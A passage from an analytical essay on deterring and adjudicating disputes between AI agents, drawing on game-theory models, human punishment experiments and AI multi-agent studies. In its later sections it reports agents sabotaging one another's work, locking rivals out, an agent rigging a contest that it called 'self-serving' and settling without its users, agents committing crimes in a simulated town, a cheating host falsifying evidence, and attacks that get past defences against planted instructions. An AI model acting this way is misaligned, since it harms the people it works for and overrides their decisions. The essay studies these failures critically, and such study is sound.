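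After the improvement, many of the attacks that look Saudi are really Israeli. At the old rates of attack, the probability that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi drops to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating against those attacks. Saudi Arabia now faces no punishment and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli from 76% to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating altogether. Israel then attacks at every opportunity too. The share of periods with an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer of them.

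The numbers were chosen to make the point, and better detection often helps. In the model, it always strengthens deterrence if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers. Reducing false alarms also always strengthens deterrence. For the manufacturer, a tool that flags more floods is of doubtful value unless it can also distinguish the supplier from somebody using the supplier's name. Signed messages, which let a recipient verify the sender, would address the more important problem of identification.

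Impostors make this harder because they choose whom to imitate. Baliga and colleagues find that impostors prefer targets who are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers routed an attack through North Korean addresses during the 2018 Winter Olympics. An impostor would similarly have reason to imitate a supplier whose agent has flooded customers before.

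An adjudicator faces the same problem, and Baliga and colleagues point out that the defender in their model could be a judge who wants to punish only the guilty. Adjudication therefore helps only if the judge has better evidence or better rules than the victim. A platform may have both, since it can examine each agent's logs and announce in advance what evidence will lead to punishment. In the model, a defender who can commit to a policy before any attack deters every attacker at least as well as one who decides after each attack. The best policy calls for more retaliation after some signals but may call for less after ambiguous ones.

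The model is less helpful on how severe a response should be. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may use the mild weapon when the threat of a harsher one would have prevented the attack. This result may overstate the case for counterstrikes over blocking. The target in the model cannot hit back, so a severe response carries no risk of a feud. The model also omits the deterrent effect of blocking, which reduces what the attacker gains. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues themselves warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack could strike the wrong party and escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

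### Central judgment with private enforcement

Medieval Iceland had courts but left enforcement to private individuals, and economists have modelled why such a system can work. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) starts with the problem of reputation in a large market. A trader has a reason to be honest with a stranger if future partners will hear about any cheating, but it would cost each trader too much to find out how everyone has behaved.

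In their model, a judge solves this by keeping records. Before a deal, a trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats, a trader who asked can complain, and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot collect them, but an unpaid judgment stays on the record, and later partners who check it will not deal honestly with the debtor. A cheat who owes $2,000 and expects $10,000 from future trade therefore has a good reason to pay.

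Traders check the record because checking protects them from known cheats and gives them the right to complain. They complain because they expect to receive damages, and their complaints keep the record accurate. An online marketplace could run such a system cheaply for AI agents, since each query would take a fraction of a second. The system would fail against an agent that can return under a new name, or one that is about to leave the market and has no future trade to lose. A deposit paid on entry would help in both cases.

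Milgrom and colleagues used private judges at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century, as their historical example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) re-examined the fairs in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* and found that public institutions enforced the contracts there. The model's logic does not depend on the example, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants managed without public courts.

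A boycott also has to attract enough people. Suppose the supplier can survive the loss of one large customer but not two. A customer who stops buying alone has to find another supplier and achieves nothing, so each will stop only if he expects the other to stop too. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) argue that law can solve this problem without a central enforcer. A public body classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable, and everyone uses its classification to predict whom the others will punish.

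Hadfield and Weingast emphasise that a boycott works only if the classification of conduct is unambiguous. A marketplace rule against "abusive messaging" could leave one customer sure that the supplier had broken it and another unsure, so neither would risk a boycott. A precise rule, such as a limit of 100 messages a minute, would be much easier for customers to enforce together, but it might also catch a harmless burst of orders.

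Specialists can also take over the punishment. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2015) compares enforcement by the whole community, whose members stop cooperating with a wrongdoer, with enforcement by specialists who can impose a penalty directly. The specialists need a reason to punish, because doing so leaves them worse off. If their methods are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish a wrongdoer once while everyone else goes on cooperating with him. The community withdraws cooperation only if the specialists fail to punish. If it also withdrew it after ordinary offences, the specialists could expect less cooperation in future and would not be willing to punish as much.

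Community enforcement works better when specialist enforcers' methods are ineffective. By this reasoning, a platform that can suspend an agent instantly should do so itself, and its users should pressure it if it doesn't. On the open internet, where no one can suspend a stranger's agent, traders would have to rely on shared records and refusal to deal.

### A rule for the flooded manufacturer

Return to the manufacturer that is losing $50 a minute to messages sent in its supplier's name. It can act at once or wait for a ruling. The following rule is a simplified illustration and not an established result, though it resembles the defender's choice in Baliga and colleagues' model. The manufacturer should strike first only if:

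π*H* > (1 − π)*C* + *R*

Here π is the probability that it has identified the right source, *H* is the loss it would suffer while waiting, *C* is the harm to an innocent target, and *R* is the expected loss from retaliation. The left side includes π because attacking the wrong machine does not stop the flood.

Suppose the manufacturer is 90% sure that the supplier's server is responsible, that disabling it would cost an innocent supplier $20,000, and, for now, that there is no retaliation. If a platform can rule in 10 minutes, waiting costs $500. The expected benefit of striking is 0.9 × $500 = $450, and the expected harm from a mistake is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, so the manufacturer should wait. If the only alternative is a court order in three days, waiting costs $216,000. The expected benefit of striking is then $194,400, so under this rule the manufacturer should strike. The expected benefit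 and harm are equal when a ruling takes about 44 minutes.

| Response | Time to a ruling | π*H* | (1 − π)*C* + *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterstrike, no retaliation | 10 minutes | $450 | $2,000 | Wait |
| Counterstrike, no retaliation | 3 days | $194,400 | $2,000 | Strike |
| Counterstrike, *R* = $50,000 | 3 days | $194,400 | $52,000 | Strike |
| Counterstrike, *R* = $216,000 | 3 days | $194,400 | $218,000 | Wait |
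| Block | 10 minutes | $450 | Near zero | Block |
| Block | 3 days | $194,400 | Near zero | Block |

Retaliation can reverse the result. If the manufacturer expects the supplier to answer with a flood that costs the same $50 a minute for three days, *R* is $216,000 and waiting is better even with a slow court. If the expected cost were $50,000, self-help would still be better than a three-day wait, but the tipping point would move from 44 minutes to about 19 hours, so a firm that expects a feud has reason to tolerate a much slower adjudicator.

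Blocking passes the test in both cases because a mistaken block does little harm and is unlikely to provoke anyone. It also weakens the case for a counterstrike, because once a filter is in place, *H* is only the loss that the filter fails to prevent. If the filter stops 99% of the damage, three days of waiting cost $2,160 instead of $216,000. The expected benefit of a counterstrike falls to $1,944, slightly less than the $2,000 of expected harm from a mistake. A counterstrike is therefore hard to justify unless blocking has failed, even when courts are slow.

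The result also depends on whether the manufacturer counts *C*, and it has little reason to unless it is liable for mistakes. Even if it is liable, it may not know how large *C* is. If the server belongs to a hospital and the harm would be $5 million, the expected cost of a mistake is $500,000, and waiting three days is better.

The rule assumes that a strike on the right machine ends the flood, although an attacker may switch to another machine. It also assumes that the adjudicator is accurate and that losses during the wait are permanent. If a court would later make the supplier repay them, *H* would be smaller. The rule leaves out any benefit from deterring future attacks and the legal limits on counterstrikes.

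The more formal models make strong assumptions. The repeated game assumes that players err independently, but copies of the same AI agent may all make the same mistake at once. The models also assume that players respond to the losses they face. An agent will do so only if its principal has built it to, or if the principal bears those losses and can change the agent's behaviour in time. Above all, the calculation for the manufacturer assumes that the manufacturer's 90% confidence is correct. An impostor could deliberately create that confidence by copying the supplier's name, message format and usual sending times.

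## Experiments with people: private punishment against a common authority

In laboratory experiments, mostly using the same game, economists have found that people often give up money to punish strangers, and that some of those punished then spend money on revenge. Many models in game theory assume instead that players punish only when they gain by it.

### A shared pot

In a common version of the public goods game, four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token he contributes, so he always earns more by keeping it. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44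 tokens and the others with 24 each.

Players typically start by contributing about half of their tokens, then give less in later rounds as they notice the free riders. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that contributions rise if players can see what each person contributed and then spend tokens to reduce another player's earnings. This is peer punishment, the laboratory version of self-help. Under pool punishment, players instead pay in advance for a common enforcer.

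The offence in this game is failing to contribute, so the game resembles agents sharing a fishing lake more than one agent flooding another. But a flooded agent also faces the choice that the game isolates, whether to accept a loss to punish the offender.

### Punishment without revenge

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) put 84 participants into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every participant chose to join either a community whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. A punisher spent one token to take three away from another member.

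Only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and its members initially earned less than the other players. By the last round, 93% had joined it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51.4, close to the 52 they would have earned with full cooperation and no punishment. The few players in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

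In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories, using the original software. Five laboratories passed all three tests that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% of players ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more in the last round. The main finding is therefore fairly solid, at least in Europe.

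However, the design protected punishers. Players had one chance to punish in each round, and the software listed them in a new random order each round, so nobody could tell whom to retaliate against. The only alternative to peer punishment in the experiment was also no punishment at all. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest adding centralised sanctions as a further option, which would test self-help against adjudication more directly.

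### When the punished can strike back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let punished players retaliate. After the usual punishment stage, anyone who had lost tokens could pay to take tokens from the player responsible. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

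The 2004 draft of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, describes one part in which 36 students changed partners every round. Without punishment, they contributed 3.6 tokens on average. With punishment and reprisals, the averages in the three sessions were 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8. In a control session where the 12 players could punish without fear of reprisal, the average was 10.4.

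The students retaliated against only a quarter of the 136 punishments. More than half of these reprisals were exactly as strong as the original punishment and 13% were stronger, so only about 3% of all punishments met with a stronger response. Fear of revenge seems to have done more harm than escalation, because it kept people from punishing free riders.

Striking back could also be useful, because players who can see who punished whom can punish those who fail to punish free riders. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separated this effect from revenge in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*. They assigned 120 students in Rennes to groups of four, and six groups played each of five versions for 20 periods.

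| What players could do after contributing | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Punish once | 15.5 |
| Punish twice, without learning who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Punish twice, knowing everyone's punishments | 10.6 |
| Punish twice, knowing only who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Punish five times, knowing everyone's punishments | 9.9 |

Revenge did much more harm than the policing of lenient players did good. When players knew only who had punished them, they earned 19.9 tokens per period, about what they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Groups with five rounds of punishment had negative average earnings in the early periods. In those groups, punishment cut each player's initial earnings by an average of 41%, not counting what the punishers spent. Some players apparently saved their punishments for the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

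The five-round version probably exaggerates how much people punish, because its rules made several small punishments cheaper than one large one. Feuds in this version persisted but did not steadily escalate. In one group, player A took five points from D, who had contributed nothing. D responded by taking one point from A, then A took three, D took two and A took two.

### Feuds in the laboratory

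A fixed number of punishment rounds limits how long a feud can last. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let the players determine the length by opening a new punishment stage whenever somebody had punished in the previous one. Players anticipated feuds and mostly avoided starting them. But when a feud could carry over from one period to the next, they avoided feuds largely by punishing free riders much less. Cooperation and earnings then fell further and further behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge.

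That experiment lasted ten periods, and a defender of private punishment could argue that its benefits take longer to appear. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested this with 120 students in Melbourne. Ten groups of four played each version for 30 periods. The table shows averages per player in each of the last 15 periods.

| Version | Contribution | Lost to punishment | Earnings |
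|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Punishment without revenge | 14.8 | 1.2 | 27.7 |
| Punishment with revenge | 12.5 | 3.2 | 24.3 |

The figures in the middle column follow from the rules, under which each punishment point took one token from the punisher and three from the target. In the version with revenge, punishment used up more than 40% of the 7.5 tokens that cooperation had added. The remaining gain was too small and uneven to distinguish from chance, although a test with ten groups per version could easily miss a modest benefit. Most of the continuing punishment came from just two feuding groups.

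The chance of revenge had broadly similar effects on earnings in these experiments, but different effects on contributions. It cut contributions sharply in Nikiforakis's original experiment and in Rennes. In Melbourne it barely changed them, and the loss came from wasted tokens instead. In either case, private punishment lost most or all of its earnings advantage once punished players could retaliate.

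Disagreement about what is fair makes feuds more likely. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, some players benefited more from the pot than others, so the players could reasonably disagree about how much each should pay. Punishment was then much more likely to start a feud. A player who thinks he has kept the rules will see punishment as an attack. Firms whose agents follow different conventions could have the same problem.

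Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger drives people to punish free riders but also drives the free riders to retaliate, unless guilt restrains them. Talking the decision over doesn't seem to help much. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three discuss each move and then studied the conversations. The teams' motives were mainly emotional, and punishment had only modest benefits whether teams or individuals decided. An AI agent need not have anything like anger, so revenge could be rarer among agents than among students, but it may also lack anything like the guilt that restrains retaliation.

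### Punishing the people who helped

Some players punish those who contributed, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, treat it as a habit that varies between cultures. Where it is common, private punishment can discourage the contributions it is supposed to protect. The replication of Gürerk's experiment does not settle how serious the problem is, because all seven laboratories were in Europe.

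Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) offer an explanation for antisocial punishment, in which players punish those who contributed more than they did. They gave players many chances to punish and found no sign of this behaviour in the first stage. The usual experiment has only one stage, so a free rider who expects punishment has to retaliate at the same time as his punishers act or not at all. Much antisocial punishment may therefore be retaliation for punishment that the free rider expects.

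If that is right, a guilty party that expects a counterstrike may attack first. A supplier that knows its agent has caused damage, and knows customers are free to hit back, would have a reason to disable the customers' systems before they can retaliate.

### Paying for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, offered both kinds of punishment in the same game. In each round, members of a group of five could stay out and take a safe €0.40, or join and decide whether to put €0.50 into a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Before seeing what others had done, players could pay €0.50 for a "police" that fined every free rider €1 for each player who had paid for it. Afterwards, they could also punish free riders themselves, paying €0.50 for each €1 fine.

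For the first ten rounds, players who contributed but did not pay for punishment faced no penalty. Players used the police slightly more than peer punishment, but used neither much. After that, the police also fined contributors who had not paid the tax. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

The word "prefer" in the paper's title is too strong. If the other four members paid the tax, a player who refused it lost €4 to save €0.50. Traulsen and colleagues describe the taxpayers as trapping one another. The experiment shows that people will keep a common enforcer once refusing to fund it is expensive, but it gives only weak evidence that they would choose one freely.

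The police were also poor value for money. A player in a fully cooperative group could earn €1.05 a round without punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone paid the tax. Players in groups with only the police earned about €0.51 on average under the stricter rule. The highest average in the experiment was €0.79, and the players would have earned more by returning to peer punishment.

Much of this cost came from the experiment's design, which followed an earlier mathematical model. Five people paid up to €2.50 a round for police, although there was usually nobody to catch. On a platform with thousands of users, each user's share of a fixed cost could be far smaller.

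In other respects the design favoured the police. They knew exactly who had contributed, never fined the wrong person and could not take bribes, so the experiment could not test the effects of a corrupt authority. Players could not single out an individual for revenge, so the experiment also could not test whether the police could prevent a feud.

### Do blows grow harder?

Most of these games are better at measuring how often people retaliate than whether each retaliation is harsher than the last. Shergill and colleagues (2003) studied escalation using physical force. They told pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger with the same force they had just felt. The force increased even though both people were trying to match it. They proposed that the brain predicts the effect of its own movements and dulls the resulting sensation, so people press too hard when trying to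 match a force from outside.

Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, found that people exchanging force do not always return more than they receive, so the force does not rise indefinitely. They started exchanges at 2 to 10 newtons and had each pair pass the force back and forth six times. People returned too much when the force was small and too little when it was large, so 16 pairs separated by a curtain settled at a moderate level, between 2 and 3 newtons in one typical pair. When another 15 pairs sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people pressed much more gently than they should have, and the force quickly faded.

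In experiments where people choose how hard to hit each other, they also match each other's aggression more than they escalate it. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* (2024), couples chose the strength of the blasts they gave each other. They answered strong blasts with strong ones, but the average strength did not rise over time, although the researchers had expected it to. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* (2025) found that aggression rose and fell in cycles, falling when one opponent backed down and the other followed after a last retaliation.

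The misjudgement of force probably does not carry over directly to AI agents. According to *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch* (2025), the brain dulls the sensation when a person presses directly but not when he controls a motor with a slider. Firms could still make a similar mistake, because a manufacturer can add up every dollar that a flood cost it but sees little of the damage its own response does to the supplier.

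### Outside the laboratory

The students in these experiments played for small sums. A token was worth 2 cents in Rennes, and the Melbourne students earned about A$44 on average, not counting a starting payment. Larger losses could make people more cautious about revenge or more determined to get it. The students also knew exactly who had contributed what, and in Melbourne they could see who had punished them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that this information favoured peer punishment, as did small groups of equals who met repeatedly. Victims of a network attack often have none of these advantages.

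Guala (2010) doubts that costly punishment explains much cooperation in real communities. He argues that the historical and anthropological evidence does not support this explanation, and that institutions that develop to manage shared resources usually enforce their rules in ways that require little sacrifice. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a field experiment in which the risk of reprisal was an important reason people did not punish strangers for breaking social norms.

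The laboratory results favor low-effort forms of self-help, such as blocking, over counterstrikes. They are therefore stronger evidence against counterstrikes than against self-help in general.

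## Experiments with AI agents in conflict

The students in the punishment games could only take tokens from one another, but AI agents that share a computer can destroy each other's work. Researchers have begun to test what these agents do when their tasks conflict. Other experiments place agents in a simulated market or town and vary the rules to see whether courts, sanctions or technical barriers reduce the damage.

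### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most direct test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to rewrite a Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy had its own machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

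The three instructions were incompatible, but nobody had told the agents to harm anyone. Every model soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. The agents shut down each other's programs, removed each other's access to the shared machine, and disguised their own software. Their methods became more aggressive as the fight went on.

Like the flooded manufacturer, an agent that finds its work overwritten can't easily tell an attack from an honest instruction that conflicts with its own. Sharing a machine also makes defence harder to distinguish from counterstrike. The manufacturer can filter messages without touching the supplier's computers, but these agents had few ways to protect their own version of the program without interfering with someone else's.

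Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to carry on. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

| Model | How the 120 runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (older) | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled |
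| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some runs after a lockout |

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 overstates how peaceful the runs were, because it describes only how they ended. In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. If a locked-out agent had been processing a firm's orders, the firm would have lost business during the lockout. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

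Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They left notes apologising for the sabotage, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly". Contrition of this kind restores cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

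### The contest that one side designed

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 invented a contest to decide who should win, agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust proposed the contest. The agent predicted in its written reasoning that Rust would probably win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned against appearing to choose the measures that favoured Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program.

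This was a primitive form of adjudication, and it stopped the fight. But nobody neutral had chosen the test, so it could have favoured whoever did, even if it was run honestly. Speed is a reasonable measure for some programs, while an owner who had asked for Go or TypeScript might have cared more about whether the firm's own engineers could maintain the code.

It also settled the matter without consulting the people it affected. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for under an agreement they knew nothing about. Most of the users were bound to be disappointed because their instructions conflicted, but the agents were wrong to decide which ones. A lawyer generally needs the client's consent to settle a case, and an agent could likewise pause and ask its principal before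 conceding.

### What the Anthropic experiment leaves open

Anthropic's published account does not describe a condition with an adjudicator, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would have fought less, or reached fairer settlements, if they could have taken the dispute to a court or a platform. It also cannot show how often such conflicts happen, because the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the administrator rights that made sabotage easy. Anthropic says behaviour in real deployment inspired the design but does not describe that behaviour.

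All three agents in a run were also copies of the same model, which may have made truces easier. Copies tend to make similar choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. If one copy finds a proposal reasonable, the others are likely to agree, but agents from rival developers might not.

Similarity between agents can also cause trouble. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, each repeating about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Retaliation would have been useless because every agent was both a culprit and a victim. Limiting how often each agent could make requests would have helped them all.

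### Little sign of revenge

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a punishment game adapted from the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and those in the group with sanctions could pay to reward or punish one another.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
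|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally cooperated less than the others. In its written reasoning, o1-mini concluded that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, and its copies contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases. The results for o3-mini show that choosing a group with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation. These models date from 2025 or earlier and better ones have replaced them, so the size of the differences between models matters more than any one score.

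*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found even less benefit from punishment. The chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the original study with people, but lowered them slightly among language-model agents. The correlation between how much punishment an agent received in one round and how much it handed out in the next was close to zero for every size of model, between −0.13 and +0.12.

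The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment was probably not revenge, so it conflicts with this less than it seems to. Each agent stood in the way of the others' tasks. On the ladder of self-help, the agents were disabling rather than retaliating, but the fight had no natural end because each agent remained an obstacle as long as it followed its instructions. If this reading is right, agents can escalate without anything like anger, and removing the conflict between their instructions should reduce the fighting more than making them forgiving would.

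### Agents that set up an authority

Agents sometimes create an authority when nobody gives them one. In all four runs of the simulation in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents that started without a government ended up obeying a single agent, directly or through a chain of others. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people would submit to a ruler to escape a war of all against all. But the ruler in the simulation was one of the agents, not a neutral judge. Four runs are also very few, and the agents may have reproduced Hobbes's account because language models learn from text that discusses it.

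A neutral mechanism is closer to adjudication. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents designed mediators and contracts for games in which each player gains by cheating, then voted on which design to use. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) summarises the results of *CoopEval* as showing that every model cheated without such a mechanism, and that contracts and mediation worked best.

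Ng and Shen then tested a wider range of institutions in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to care only about its own gain. During the 200 rounds, they added programs that always cheated, until these programs made up 16 of the 34 traders. The last column shows the honest agents' average total gain.

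| Institution | How it worked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides agreed, a neutral program carried out the trade | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties | Agents dropped cheats and asked for new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warned, fined and suspended cheats | 1,288 |
| None | Agents could only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader who broke a signed contract paid a penalty | 1,130 |
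| Public reputation | Everyone saw each trader's score | 1,105 |
| Complaint court | Victims paid a fee to bring a claim | 852 |
| Paid retaliation | An agent spent 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

The two forms of self-help in the table gave opposite results. Cutting ties, which is a refusal to deal and the mildest step on the ladder, did about 12% better than having no institution. Paid retaliation did worst of all, even though it was anonymous and agents did not have to fear revenge. Ng and Shen explain that most agents left it to others to pay for punishment.

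Adjudication did not do well either. The court charged a victim 1 point to file a complaint and awarded 3 if the claim succeeded. If it failed, the victim lost the fee and paid a fine of 2. Filing was worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeded 60%, since the victim stood to gain 2 points or lose 3. A real victim's chance should have been well above that, because the court could check a public record of every trade. Yet agents rarely filed. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the risk of a fine, which suggests that even a small charge can keep agents away from an accurate court.

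The mediator succeeded by making cheating impossible in the trades it handled. Like a smart contract, it could do this only because a program can check whether goods have changed hands.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. When they later tested six attacks on the mediated market, the strongest cut honest agents' gains by 13%, but the weakest raised them by 14%. They suggest that the first, clumsy attackers added trade. Chance alone could also produce changes this large, in which case mediation's lead over cutting ties is uncertain. The result for paid retaliation, 43% below the result with no institution, is harder to attribute to chance.

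### Rules with and without enforcement

Giving agents a rule is much easier than enforcing it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a market where two AI-run firms chose how much to produce of two goods. The firms could raise their profits at customers' expense by each taking over one good. The researchers classed this division of the market as severe in 50% of runs with no rule, 44.4% with an instruction forbidding it, and 5.6% with enforcement. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and three mixed pairs.

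The enforcer was an ordinary program that monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. It imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Enforcement reduced collusion for every model and pair, whereas the instruction alone made it slightly worse for one model, GPT-5 Mini.

The measurement is weak because the enforcer punished firms for concentrating production, and the study used similar measures of concentration to judge whether they had colluded. The firms may have learned to stay within the limits without competing much harder, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds. Still, the result fits what Anthropic saw when it had groups of agents build a game. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to follow its assignments made little difference. The commentary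 on Anthropic's work attributes this to the chief executive having a title but no power to cancel anyone's work.

### A town with a dishonest host

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined enforcement in a simulated town where ten agents worked, talked and voted, and could also steal, burn buildings and attack each other. All ten ran on a version of Grok, a model whose agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation. The researchers developed the enforcement system they were testing, but registered their predictions in advance and reported every run.

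In one study, an agent could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the system punished the offender if it could prove the report. A tamper-proof record of every action raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%. But punishment did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor that was instructed to create conflict and committed 86% of the crimes. Offenders typically committed another crime within one hour of game time after being punished, and they also attacked the agents that had reported them.

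Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a sanction may do little if it leaves an agent's instructions unchanged. That may be right, but the penalties were also too low to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. They estimate that a typical crime gained the offender 80 points and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. A penalty of 500 points would have better tested whether these agents respond to punishment at all.

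A rule that rejected the four criminal actions before they took effect cut crimes to zero in every run, compared with 191 crimes in five runs without enforcement and about 260 with reports and punishment. But the rule could stop only the actions it listed. When the researchers allowed each type of crime up to a limit, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching.

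The last study divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. In some runs, that organisation let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others. In the alternative arrangement, each organisation checked a shared record for itself, and none ruled on the conduct of its own agents.

| Who enforced the rules | Crimes in five runs | False accusations upheld |
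|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | None made |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

These figures mostly follow from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues say. The victims' behaviour was less predictable. Although the cheating host upheld none of their 42 complaints, the two honest organisations filed more on the second day than on the first. They did not try to retaliate any more than under an honest host, and nobody proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents. This is weak evidence of respect for the law, because the researchers had told the agents that the system proved every reported crime. That was false when the host cheated, but the agents may never have realised this.

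The shared record removes the need for a single judge, but it lets each organisation veto the others' actions. The study did not test a case in which a cheating organisation used its veto to block a rival's legitimate work.

### How well defences stop attacks

Defensive measures can also fail, and their measured success depends heavily on who tests them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which Nasr and others attacked 12 recent defences against hostile or hidden instructions. In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

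Checks between agents have worked better than written instructions to each agent. In a system of six agents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe, 67% of agents remained vulnerable to at least one violation of their limits when written instructions were the only protection. Checking and signing messages between agents reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. In another test, a protocol that re-examined suspicious actions and passed critical ones to a more trusted model raised a measure of safety from 50% to 96%.

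Protection can also make an agent less useful. An agent using CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from changing what an agent does, completed 77% of a set of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for a firm that handles payments. An attack success rate of 4.2% is more worrying, because an automated attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance, 1,000 attempts would produce about 42 successes. Blocking therefore only delays a persistent attacker, and a firm still needs someone who can shut the attacker down.

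### Cheating that spreads

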